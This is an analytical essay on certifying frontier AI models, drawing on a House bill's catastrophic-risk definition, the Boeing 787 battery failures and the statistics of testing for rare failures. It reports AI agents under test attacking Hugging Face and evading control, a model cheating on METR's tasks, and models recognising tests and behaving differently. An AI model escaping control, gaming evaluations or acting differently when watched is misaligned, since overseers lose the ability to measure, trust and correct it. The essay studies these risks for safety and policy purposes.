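The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has a definition of catastrophic risk that combines broad outcomes with a list of causes. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

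- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

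The table applies this definition to five invented cases and one real one.

| Case | Listed conduct? | Enough harm in one incident? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a group unpublished help with a pathogen, and 200 people die in one outbreak | Yes, help with a weapon | Yes | Yes |
| A model patiently tutors the group using published papers, with the same result | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
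| A model that runs a rail network makes a mistake, and 80 passengers die in a crash | No | Yes | No |
| A model gives doctors slightly wrong doses, and 300 patients die separately over two years | No | No | No |
| Trading agents set off a panic, and shares lose $2 trillion | Probably not | No | No |
| OpenAI agents under test attack Hugging Face in July 2026 | Yes, a cyberattack and loss of control | Apparently not | The conduct is; the harm apparently fell short |

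The rail crash shows how a list of causes can exclude harms that a broadly defined outcome would cover. Eighty deaths in one event are well over the threshold, but an honest mistake is neither murder nor assault, and the model never escaped anyone's control. The drafters listed crimes that people commit on purpose and left out negligence, even though a model making a mistake while running an important system is not a far-fetched danger.

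The doses don't meet the definition because they match none of the listed conduct and there is no single incident. Deleting the words "single incident" would create another problem, because a definition that simply added up deaths could treat many widely used products as catastrophic. For example, if 100 million people used a model and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from a mistake it made, about 100 people would die each year. The phrase keeps the law focused on sudden disasters, so a certificate based on that definition would offer no assurance about slow ones.

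The tutoring case depends on what counts as public information. The group could have found every fact it learned in a library, but not the patient explanation suited to its own mistakes. A developer could argue that the exclusion for public information applies, and a regulator could argue that the tutoring is itself help unavailable elsewhere. A certifier would have to choose an interpretation before designing any test.

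In the real case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was probably the escape that Representative Houchin mentioned in the press release that Rep. Lori Trahan's office issued about the bill. The definition works fairly well here. It covers development and use as well as release, so it applies even though the agents were still being tested. "Evading control" also describes an outcome rather than a method, so the drafters didn't have to predict how the agents would do it.

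Judging by public accounts, the incident caused far less harm than fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But the definition is about risk, so the incident could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk if a similar one might foreseeably do far more harm. Someone would have to judge whether it might, though not for reporting purposes, because the bill lists loss of control as a "critical safety incident" whatever the damage. The invented certificate, which covers forty pathogens, would have remained valid throughout the attack.

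The word "foreseeable" could matter more than any of the thresholds, but its meaning is unclear from the definition. If the developer must have been able to foresee the particular way a model causes harm, the definition leaves out the hazards that nobody listed. It covers many of them if it is enough to foresee that a model might somehow escape control.

The bill's history also gives some idea of how quickly a list can change. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new language on containing models because of the incident. By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill to add wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She had published a summary of the new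 version but not its full text (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Four months is quick for Congress, but a developer can release several models in that time.

### What a certifier can sign

A certifier's statement that a model met its listed requirements is narrow, but it is worth having when the listed hazards are serious, as biological weapons and attacks on power grids are.

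Some requirements also protect against hazards that nobody has listed. Secure containment during testing, the kind of requirement Subramanyam's proposal points towards, limits the harm a model can do outside, whatever it turns out to be capable of. So does a reliable way to withdraw a model from use within minutes. A certifier can inspect and test both, so they belong on any list of requirements. They don't cover every hazard, since containment doesn't protect a paying customer from a model's bad advice.

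The certifier can also report how many people searched for further hazards, for how long, with what access, and when they last found something new. A reader could then distinguish a model that specialists had studied for a year from one they had studied for a week.

None of this would justify claiming that the model has no other serious hazards, or that unlisted hazards are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Honest certifiers would state this limit on the certificate's front page and name the known omissions. If they wrote that nobody had assessed mistakes in running transport systems, for example, a rail operator would know that it needed a separate assessment.

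## Special conditions for novel aircraft designs

Aviation authorities often have to certify aircraft with features that regulators didn't foresee when they wrote the rules. They then write extra safety requirements for that one design, called special conditions. A regulator could do the same for a frontier model that existing requirements don't fully cover. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed an aviation-style regime for frontier models.

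The US regulator saw the main danger of the Boeing 787's batteries years in advance and wrote a requirement to address it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) that the regulator then certified the battery without adequate evidence that it met the requirement.

### How the procedure works

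A new type of airliner needs a type certificate, which is the authority's statement that the design meets the safety regulations. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues this certificate. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a certification plan, which sets out the tests and analyses that will show compliance. The requirements that apply to a design are called its certification basis. For large passenger aircraft, most of them come from Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations.

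Part 25 assumes a certain state of technology. The FAA deals with designs that go beyond it under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Special conditions*. The procedure has five steps:

1. The FAA finds that the design has a novel or unusual feature.
2. It finds that the existing standards are inadequate or inappropriate for that feature.
3. It drafts requirements that would make the design as safe as the existing regulations make a conventional one.
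4. It publishes the draft, takes comments and answers them.
5. It adds the final conditions to the certification basis, and the manufacturer has to meet them like any other rule.

FAA staff do much of the early work on special conditions in issue papers, which record why the current rules fall short, what might fill the gap and which technical questions are still open. The manufacturer participates fully in developing the conditions. Special conditions are not rare, and the 787 alone had them on fourteen subjects.

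Section 21.17(b) provides another route for whole aircraft that fit no established category, such as airships. The FAA assembles a complete set of requirements for them, using existing rules where they fit and writing new criteria for the rest. This route is probably a closer parallel for today's frontier models than special conditions are, because there is no general rulebook for a special condition to add to.

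### The 787 battery

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. One would be the main battery, and another would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The FAA had written its existing rules for lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries. A lithium-ion cell is more prone to thermal runaway, in which a faulty cell heats itself faster and faster until it bursts or catches fire. The heat can then set off the cells next to it.

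The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine requirements for the batteries. It drew on the experience of phone and electric vehicle companies, which had already run into safety problems with the technology. Condition 2 required the design to rule out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Other conditions covered toxic gases, corrosive leaks, automatic control of charging, and the heat from a short circuit in the battery or any of its cells.

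In its comments, the pilots' union asked that the conditions keep explosive and toxic gases out of the cabin and require Boeing to provide a way of putting out a battery fire. The FAA issued the conditions unchanged, replying that they already limited gases to safe quantities and aimed to prevent fires altogether.

Boeing then had to show that the battery complied. Under the guidance it followed, a failure that would normally destroy an aircraft and kill many people should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For a failure that might kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit was once in ten million. Boeing classified a battery fire as the first kind of failure and a battery venting smoke without fire as the second. It predicted that a cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours.

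On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, minutes after the passengers had left. One cell in a battery had short-circuited internally, and thermal runaway had spread to the other seven. A mechanic saw flames, and one firefighter had minor injuries. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its main battery failed. The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet that day, and authorities in other countries also stopped 787 flights.

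The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by then, so two failures meant a rate of about one in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but bad luck is a poor explanation. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more ventings in so few hours would have been about 1 in 74,000.

| What Boeing assumed | Its evidence | What investigators found |
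|---|---|---|
| A cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours | No failures among some 14,000 similar cells in industrial use | Two batteries vented in under 52,000 hours |
| A short circuit would affect only one cell | One test in 2006, in which a nail pierced a cell | All eight cells went into runaway at Boston |
| Only overcharging could cause a fire | An analysis of known types of failure | The Boston fire followed an internal short circuit, without overcharging |
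| The battery could operate at up to 70 °C | The limit for nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft, and tests that heated cells until they vented | Cells began to heat themselves at about 62 °C |

### Why the certifiers missed it

The nail test was meant to reproduce an internal short circuit. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail into one cell of an early version of the battery. Smoke came out, and the neighbouring cells got warmer but didn't vent. Boeing concluded that thermal runaway would not spread between cells.

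But the nail test was run at the temperature of a typical flight, around 10 to 15 °C, instead of the 70 °C maximum. The battery case was also not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. Japanese investigators later repeated the experiment on three batteries. Thermal runaway spread in the two grounded batteries, tested at 70 °C and 30 °C, but not in the ungrounded one, tested at 30 °C. In a US test at 70 °C, it spread through an ungrounded battery too. Boeing, GS Yuasa and Thales, the contractor between them, said there had been other nail tests but had no records for the NTSB to review.

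The failure rate had a similar weakness. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's statistical method was normal for the industry, but it found no documented comparison between the stresses on a battery in a factory and those on a battery in an aircraft, which repeatedly changes altitude.

There had also been a warning in November 2006, when a 787 development battery went into thermal runaway while charging and started a fire at a supplier's building. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit, followed by overcharging of at least one other cell.

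The mistake lay in the evidence Boeing and the FAA chose, not in the wording of the special conditions. Condition 2 named the outcome and left the causes open, so it covered runaway however it began. The NTSB found that no certification document linked each condition to the assumptions behind it and the tests that would check it. As a result, neither FAA engineers nor the Boeing employees authorised to check some of the company's work on the FAA's behalf noticed that nobody had planned a runaway test on the final battery. It can't have helped that GS Yuasa ran its nail test five months before the FAA published its draft conditions.

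The redesigned battery had better insulation between the cells, and Boeing put it inside a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The enclosure and duct protect the aircraft even if Boeing is wrong again about whether runaway can spread, and they provide much of what the pilots' union had asked for in 2007. The NTSB thought Boeing should have been this cautious from the start. The guidance Boeing used recommended extra caution, in the analysis or the design, wherever a manufacturer couldn't fully justify a critical assumption.

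A joint team from the FAA and Boeing was more favourable, concluding in March 2014 that the 787 was soundly designed and that both organisations had effective ways of finding and correcting problems, including after certification. That conclusion has some support, since nobody died and the redesigned aircraft were cleared to fly about 100 days after the grounding. But correcting problems after they occur is adequate only if the first failures are small, and one of the 787's failures happened in flight.

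### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation authorities have not yet settled how to certify software that learns. For conventional aircraft software, engineers break each function into detailed requirements and check the code against them. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, so any particular part of the network may not correspond to a requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its work on machine learning, says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

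The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out the agency's general plan. Its principles include relying on existing regulations as far as possible and proceeding incrementally (FAA slides, 2024). The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation. According to a passage of the roadmap quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the need to show that each new version is safe limits how often a manufacturer can update even a fixed system. That limit would be severe for AI companies, which update their products frequently. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these applications confidently, though the work behind it ended in 2024.

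Europe has more detailed proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI partly by how much human involvement it requires. Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA also wanted to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

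In June 2026 EASA published further draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The guidance is a concept paper for consultation, so it is not binding.

EASA would have applicants declare the conditions in which a system will operate and show that it works safely within them. For example, a manufacturer might declare that its software recognises runways from camera images, in daylight, at a list of airports. The certifier could then check whether the training data included enough images with rain, low sun and worn runway paint. The same approach might work for a language model that summarises maintenance records, though it wouldn't cover the model's other uses.

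### A special condition for a frontier model

Suppose the company behind the invented model plans a version 4 whose copies share a memory, where any copy can leave notes that other copies can read and act on. Suppose also that a regulator's existing general safety rules require testers to examine one copy at a time.

Shared memory would then count as a novel feature. The existing rules would also be inadequate, because an attacker could plant an instruction in one conversation and have it reach thousands of copies, or split a dangerous task into pieces that each look harmless. The regulator might require the copies together to refuse any task that a single copy must refuse.

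The 787 suggests how to check this. Specialists should repeatedly try to spread forbidden tasks across many copies of the finished version, with the tools and filters that customers will get. The developer should write down its assumptions, for instance that its filters can recognise a dangerous task from one piece of it. It should also plan for the assumption being wrong, perhaps by building a control that does the job of the steel enclosure by stopping every copy and erasing the memory within minutes.

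The developer would have to tell the regulator about the feature, as Boeing did seven years before it received its certificate. A law could require this for anything the developer deliberately designs. But a developer can't report an unplanned ability, such as skill at breaking into hospital networks, until tests reveal it, and by then the model may be nearly ready for sale. Dangerous test results would therefore have to trigger the procedure too, though it would still not be triggered by abilities that nobody tests for.

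Timing is also a problem. The battery conditions took effect 38 months after Boeing's disclosure: 18 months to the issue paper, 13 more to the draft, and 7 more to the effective date. A developer that released a major model every six months would release six in that time. The wait didn't delay the 787, which wasn't certified for another 45 months. But if preparing the conditions took the same share of a six-month development cycle, the regulator would have to finish in less than three months.

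The FAA can issue special conditions faster when a feature has come up before. The 787's conditions resembled ones the FAA had adopted for the Airbus A380 in December 2006. The FAA issued its *Special Conditions* (2008), for a lithium-ion battery in the satellite equipment of some Boeing 767s, in final form while it was still asking for comments. AI companies often copy each other's features, so a regulator could probably reuse its work in the same way. But reuse doesn't necessarily lead to a general rule. Ten years after the 787 conditions, the FAA was still dealing with lithium batteries one design at a time, and its *Special Conditions* (2017) covered non-rechargeable ones on the 787-9.

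If a regulator couldn't write the special conditions in time, it could order the developer to leave the new feature switched off. That would work for shared memory, but an unplanned ability would be much harder to switch off because it is part of the model and filters may not reliably block it.

### How far the comparison holds

Special conditions must provide safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations. For aircraft this standard is fairly clear, because regulators have agreed on acceptable failure rates and have decades of flight records to compare them with. Nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of catastrophe for frontier models. A regulator could ask that each model be no more dangerous than the last, but would then be assuming that the earlier model was safe, and total risk would still rise as more people used the models.

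Engineers also know a good deal about the conditions in which a battery will operate, since they can measure the temperature of its compartment and calculate the largest current it will have to supply. The design of a certified aircraft is fairly stable too. By contrast, a frontier model's uses are open-ended, and its developer keeps updating it.

The most important difference may be that battery failures are better understood scientifically than AI failures. After the 787s were grounded, investigators could pierce more battery cells, measure the temperature at which self-heating began and work out why the failure had spread. AI developers can often reproduce a dangerous answer, but they usually can't work out from the model's internal structure when it will give another. A model might also strategically underperform in a test, which a battery can't do, but the FAA's AI principles treat AI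 as an engineering tool.

The 787's certifiers had all these advantages and still accepted one unrepresentative test as proof. The procedure was useful in that it led the FAA to identify the right hazard. But following it would not by itself make anyone as confident in a frontier model as passengers are in an airliner.

AI certification can adopt the regulator's power to write a binding requirement for a single product, and the rule that the product gets no certificate until it meets that requirement. Developers could also be required to declare novel features during design. The certifier could accept a requirement as met only after tracing it to a test of the finished model under the worst conditions the model is likely to face.

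This depends on people who can tell a good test from a bad one. The NTSB recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts, where practical, to advise on new technology, starting early in the certification process. An AI regulator would need such panels even more but would have trouble filling them, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

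## What testing can show about rare catastrophes

Boeing predicted that a 787 battery cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, it would have needed about 30 million hours without a failure. Catastrophes caused by frontier models ought to be even rarer. A certifier who relies on tests therefore has to know how many are enough, and whether they resemble real use closely enough to count as evidence.

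### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance p of failing, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out failure rates so high that a clean record would have been a fluke. If the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of being fooled, e^(−pn) has to be 0.05 or less, so n has to be at least ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. For any level of confidence C, the number of failure-free trials needed is

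n ≥ ln(1/(1 − C)) / p

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3.0/n at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/n at 99 per cent. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent therefore takes only about 1.5 times as many tests for the same bound, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many at the same confidence.

Aviation allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that a system meets this limit at 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing, which is 342,000 years for one unit or 342 years for a thousand units running day and night. The limit is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of such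 a failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on each aircraft.

Tests of driverless cars have the same problem, because road deaths are rare. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least this safe. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. In practice they will have some fatal crashes, and estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Testers could still learn something useful about injuries from a few million miles, because injuries are more common.

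Testers can get through trials of a language model much faster, because they can run thousands of copies at once. To show that a model produces a catastrophic output in fewer than one session in a billion, they need 3 billion clean sessions. At an assumed cent per session, these would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer can afford.

But a rate of one in a billion is far too high for a large service. At 500 million sessions a day, which is an assumption but plausible for the largest services, it would mean a catastrophic output every two days on average. To show that such outputs happen less than once a decade, testers would need about 5.5 trillion sessions without one, at a cost of $55 billion. Showing that a service of any size produces fewer than one in T years takes about 3T years of its own traffic. The limit that Buhl and colleagues sketched, one chance in ten million per year,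 would take 30 million years of traffic.

### What a perfect record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a perfect record should lead someone to expect. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose the observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

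t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next 9,000. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before the system had an even chance of surviving the next billion.

An observer with good reason to trust the system may start from a more favourable belief, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. In one example, the observer can test for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer essentially has to believe it before testing begins.

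Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), but they found that testing can establish extremely low failure rates if a system rarely has to act and each trial runs quickly. For a system that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of years. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second.

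Frontier models partly fit the exception, since testers can run sessions far faster than any one customer would. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very large test campaigns possible. They added that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment works and whether the "oracle", which judges each output right or wrong, can be trusted. Nobody can read 3 billion conversations, so another program has to grade them. If that program misses half the dangerous answers at random, the testers need twice as many sessions, but if it misses every dangerous answer of one kind, such as instructions hidden in computer code, running more sessions won't reveal them.

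### Safeguards that fail together

Hardware engineers get high reliability from less reliable parts by duplicating them. Some software engineers have copied the idea by having separate teams write versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions, each wrong about once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. An AI developer might hope for a similar gain in reliability from combining a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with separate filters on users' questions and the model's answers.

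*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. The versions were reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of about 7 in 10,000.

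If the 27 versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight versions failed together. The students found the same parts of the problem hard. More than one, for example, forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The students hadn't copied from each other, and failures matched between the two universities as well as within each.

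Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, and they didn't conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and the two later responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain over a single one. But multiplying the versions' failure rates together doesn't give the failure rate of the combined system. The question has become topical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes. Versions written by similar models may well share even more mistakes than versions written by students.

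Littlewood and Strigini attribute the shared failures to some inputs being harder than others. Suppose one dangerous request in a thousand is hard to recognise, and each of two filters misses a random half of the hard requests but catches all other dangerous requests. Each filter then misses one dangerous request in 2,000. Multiplying those rates gives one in 4 million getting past both, but the true figure is one in 4,000. An attacker will also look for the hard requests.

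Testing can't easily settle whether safeguards are independent. Butler and Finelli describe a system whose versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run it for a hundred years and probably not see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

### Assumptions that frontier models break

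This arithmetic assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Testers can roughly achieve that for a telephone exchange, but it is much harder for a frontier model, partly because some of its users are trying to make it fail.

Suppose an odd phrasing gets a model to explain how to spread a pathogen, and ordinary users stumble on it once in ten billion sessions. A test of 3 billion ordinary sessions would miss it about three times in four. But an attacker who suspects a weakness can try thousands of variations, building on whichever gets closest, and post the one that works online. After that, the model fails whenever someone pastes it in. Random testing can put an upper bound on the rate of accidental failures. To test for deliberate misuse, testers need people to attack the model, and nobody can draw a representative sample of the people who might attack it next year.

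A system's failure rate can also change when people use it differently. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a system in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to convert it for another. Suppose a model fails only in conversations about biology, and only in one in a million of those. If one conversation in a thousand is about biology, the model fails once in a billion conversations overall. If the company then adds a tool for laboratories and the share rises to one in fifty, the same model fails once in 50 million conversations, twenty times as often.

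The newest difficulty is that models can sometimes recognise a test. Researchers found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though far from perfectly. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported cases where a model's written reasoning included a statement that the situation was probably a test. In some experiments, models behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. These findings don't establish that any model on sale is hiding a dangerous ability. A model may behave better in tests just because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

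Tests provide less evidence if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, whatever the reason. If a model misbehaves only in sessions that it doesn't recognise as tests, and it recognises 99 per cent of them, then 3 billion test sessions provide only as much evidence as 30 million unrecognised ones. The certifier wouldn't know the recognition rate, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real conversations, but this works less well for agents, because the testers have to fake the bank account or laboratory that the agent is supposed to be using.

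### A measurement that depends on the scoring

Catastrophic failures are hard to measure because they are rare, but testers can struggle to measure even abilities that a model shows all the time. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model tried to cheat on some tasks, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

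| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to readings from a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots, which would make anyone doubt the scale.

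Suppose a certificate required a time horizon below 50 hours, on the theory that a model limited to short tasks can't carry out a long attack alone. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet the requirement under METR's standard scoring and fail it under either alternative. The standard scoring is sensible for judging how useful a model is, since a customer wants the work done properly. A safety certifier has more reason to worry about cheating, because a model that gets around the rules of a test has shown a skill that could be dangerous elsewhere. With the most cautious scoring, the certifier could refuse the certificate but would still have no figure that anyone could certify. METR also based its view of the model on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

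### Ways around the arithmetic

The best way to avoid running 3 billion test sessions is to show that a model lacks an ability, rather than that it rarely uses it. Suppose experts agree that any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would complete at least 30 per cent of a set of simpler laboratory-planning tasks. If a model fails all 20 tasks it is given, the chance that it has the ability is small, because a model with a 30 per cent success rate would fail all 20 only 0.08 per cent of the time.

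This argument depends on the 30 per cent being right and on the testers getting the model's best performance. A dangerous model can fail all 20 if it holds back or the testers prompt it badly, and someone may later find a better method than the testers used. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that passes. Its developer then has to rely on safeguards, and testing those raises the same difficulties with rare failures.

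Conservative Bayesian inference is a more mathematical reply. Prior belief still matters a great deal, as Littlewood and Strigini argued, but the assessor has to defend only part of it. The assessor might claim, for example, a 90 per cent chance that the system can't fail in the relevant way at all. The assessor then uses whichever full set of beliefs consistent with that claim gives the worst result.

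The gain can be large. If a system has passed n tests without failing, an observer who started by treating all failure rates as equally plausible would give it a one in eleven chance of getting through ten times as many real uses without failing. An assessor who can defend the 90 per cent can promise a chance of at least about 93 per cent, whatever the truth about the other 10 per cent. This is because high failure rates would probably have shown up in the tests, and very low ones are unlikely to cause trouble in the period that matters.

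In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of thinking about the "probability of perfection". They argued that good engineering practice is evidence that software has no faults, but doesn't directly support any particular failure rate. An assessor might defend a high probability of perfection for a nuclear shutdown program a few lines long. For a capable frontier model, perfection would mean that no input produces the dangerous output, and people keep finding inputs that get past safeguards. If the assessor can defend only a 10 per cent chance of perfection, the guarantee falls from 93 per cent to about 16. The method is more useful for a weak model, where "can't fail" means that the model lacks the ability. In that case it lets a certifier combine the 20 failed tasks with other evidence.

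Researchers have also tried to predict rare outputs from less rare ones. A language model assigns some probability to almost any answer, so they can estimate how likely each of 10,000 prompts is to produce a harmful answer, even if none does during the test. They then track how the highest probability rises as they add prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-ten-million chance, the pattern suggests that the worst of a billion prompts would have about a one-in-a-hundred chance.

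This gets much more information out of each test than counting failures does, but the pattern may not continue. Butler and Finelli examined a similar idea, that engineers could use the record of finding and fixing bugs to predict reliability they couldn't test. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth, and the decline roughly followed a line that they could extend. If the line held, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that experiments at ordinary failure rates can show that such a line is wrong, but can't confirm that it holds at extremely low rates. An alarming extrapolation is therefore a good reason for a certifier to refuse a certificate, but a reassuring one is a poor reason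 to issue it.

Safety engineers would say that nobody was supposed to rely so heavily on tests. Feakins and colleagues, for example, would also count early decisions, such as whether to build a model that performs better but whose written reasoning is harder to follow. Such decisions probably affect the risk, but their effect is harder to quantify. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give a 92 per cent chance. Frontier developers can't yet claim even ten successes, because nobody has shown that any of their models has an extremely low rate of catastrophic failure.

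Aviation's software standard prescribes careful development but doesn't require a failure rate. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini complained that this meant demanding a very low rate and then accepting a method that couldn't demonstrate it. Airliners' safety record is some evidence that the approach works anyway, but it comes from designs that changed gradually over decades. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

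Developers can also design systems so that no single piece of software has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s under which safety-critical software is never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability has to come from separate protection. A frontier developer could build a simple switch that cuts off every copy of a model. At 95 per cent confidence, 30,000 drills without a failure would show that the switch fails less than once in 10,000 uses. At a minute each, the drills would take about three weeks. Butler and Finelli exempted slow, simple systems of this kind. The switch would protect only against harm that somebody notices in time, and it couldn't recall instructions that a user has already copied.

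Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that science can justify "relatively modest". A certificate could still state those levels without exaggerating them. Suppose 30 expert teams each spend two months trying to get pathogen instructions out of a model, and all of them fail. The certifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one such team in ten would succeed. That result would clearly distinguish the model from one that most teams break within a day.

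Showing that an attempt has at most a one-in-ten chance of success would not rule out a catastrophe. If ten real groups with the same skills as the testers tried each year, the evidence would still allow about one success a year. Lowering that limit to one a century would take some 3,000 failed test attempts, and there may not be enough experts in the world to make them. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested acknowledging when the evidence is insufficient. The decision to go ahead is then a social and political one about acceptable risk, they wrote, and engineers should not stretch their evidence to make it look technical. A certifier could sign the one-in-ten claim, but a legislature or regulator would have to decide whether that risk is low enough.

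## Capability gains after the certificate is issued

A model can become more dangerous after it is certified, even without being retrained. For example, thirty expert teams may fail to get pathogen instructions out of a model before certification, and another team may succeed months later because it has a better prompting method or a new tool. Whether the certificate still applies depends first on what it covers.

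### What exactly is certified

A certificate can cover only the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. It can also cover the weights together with safeguards such as filters, or the whole product, including the tools, memory and other software that customers get. The broadest certificate covers the product as used by particular people for particular work. The same change can end one of these certificates and leave another in force.

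| Change | Weights | Weights with safeguards | Whole product | Product in its setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model further on biology papers | Ended | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| The company loosens a filter | In force | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| The company adds a web search tool | In force | In force | Ended | Ended |
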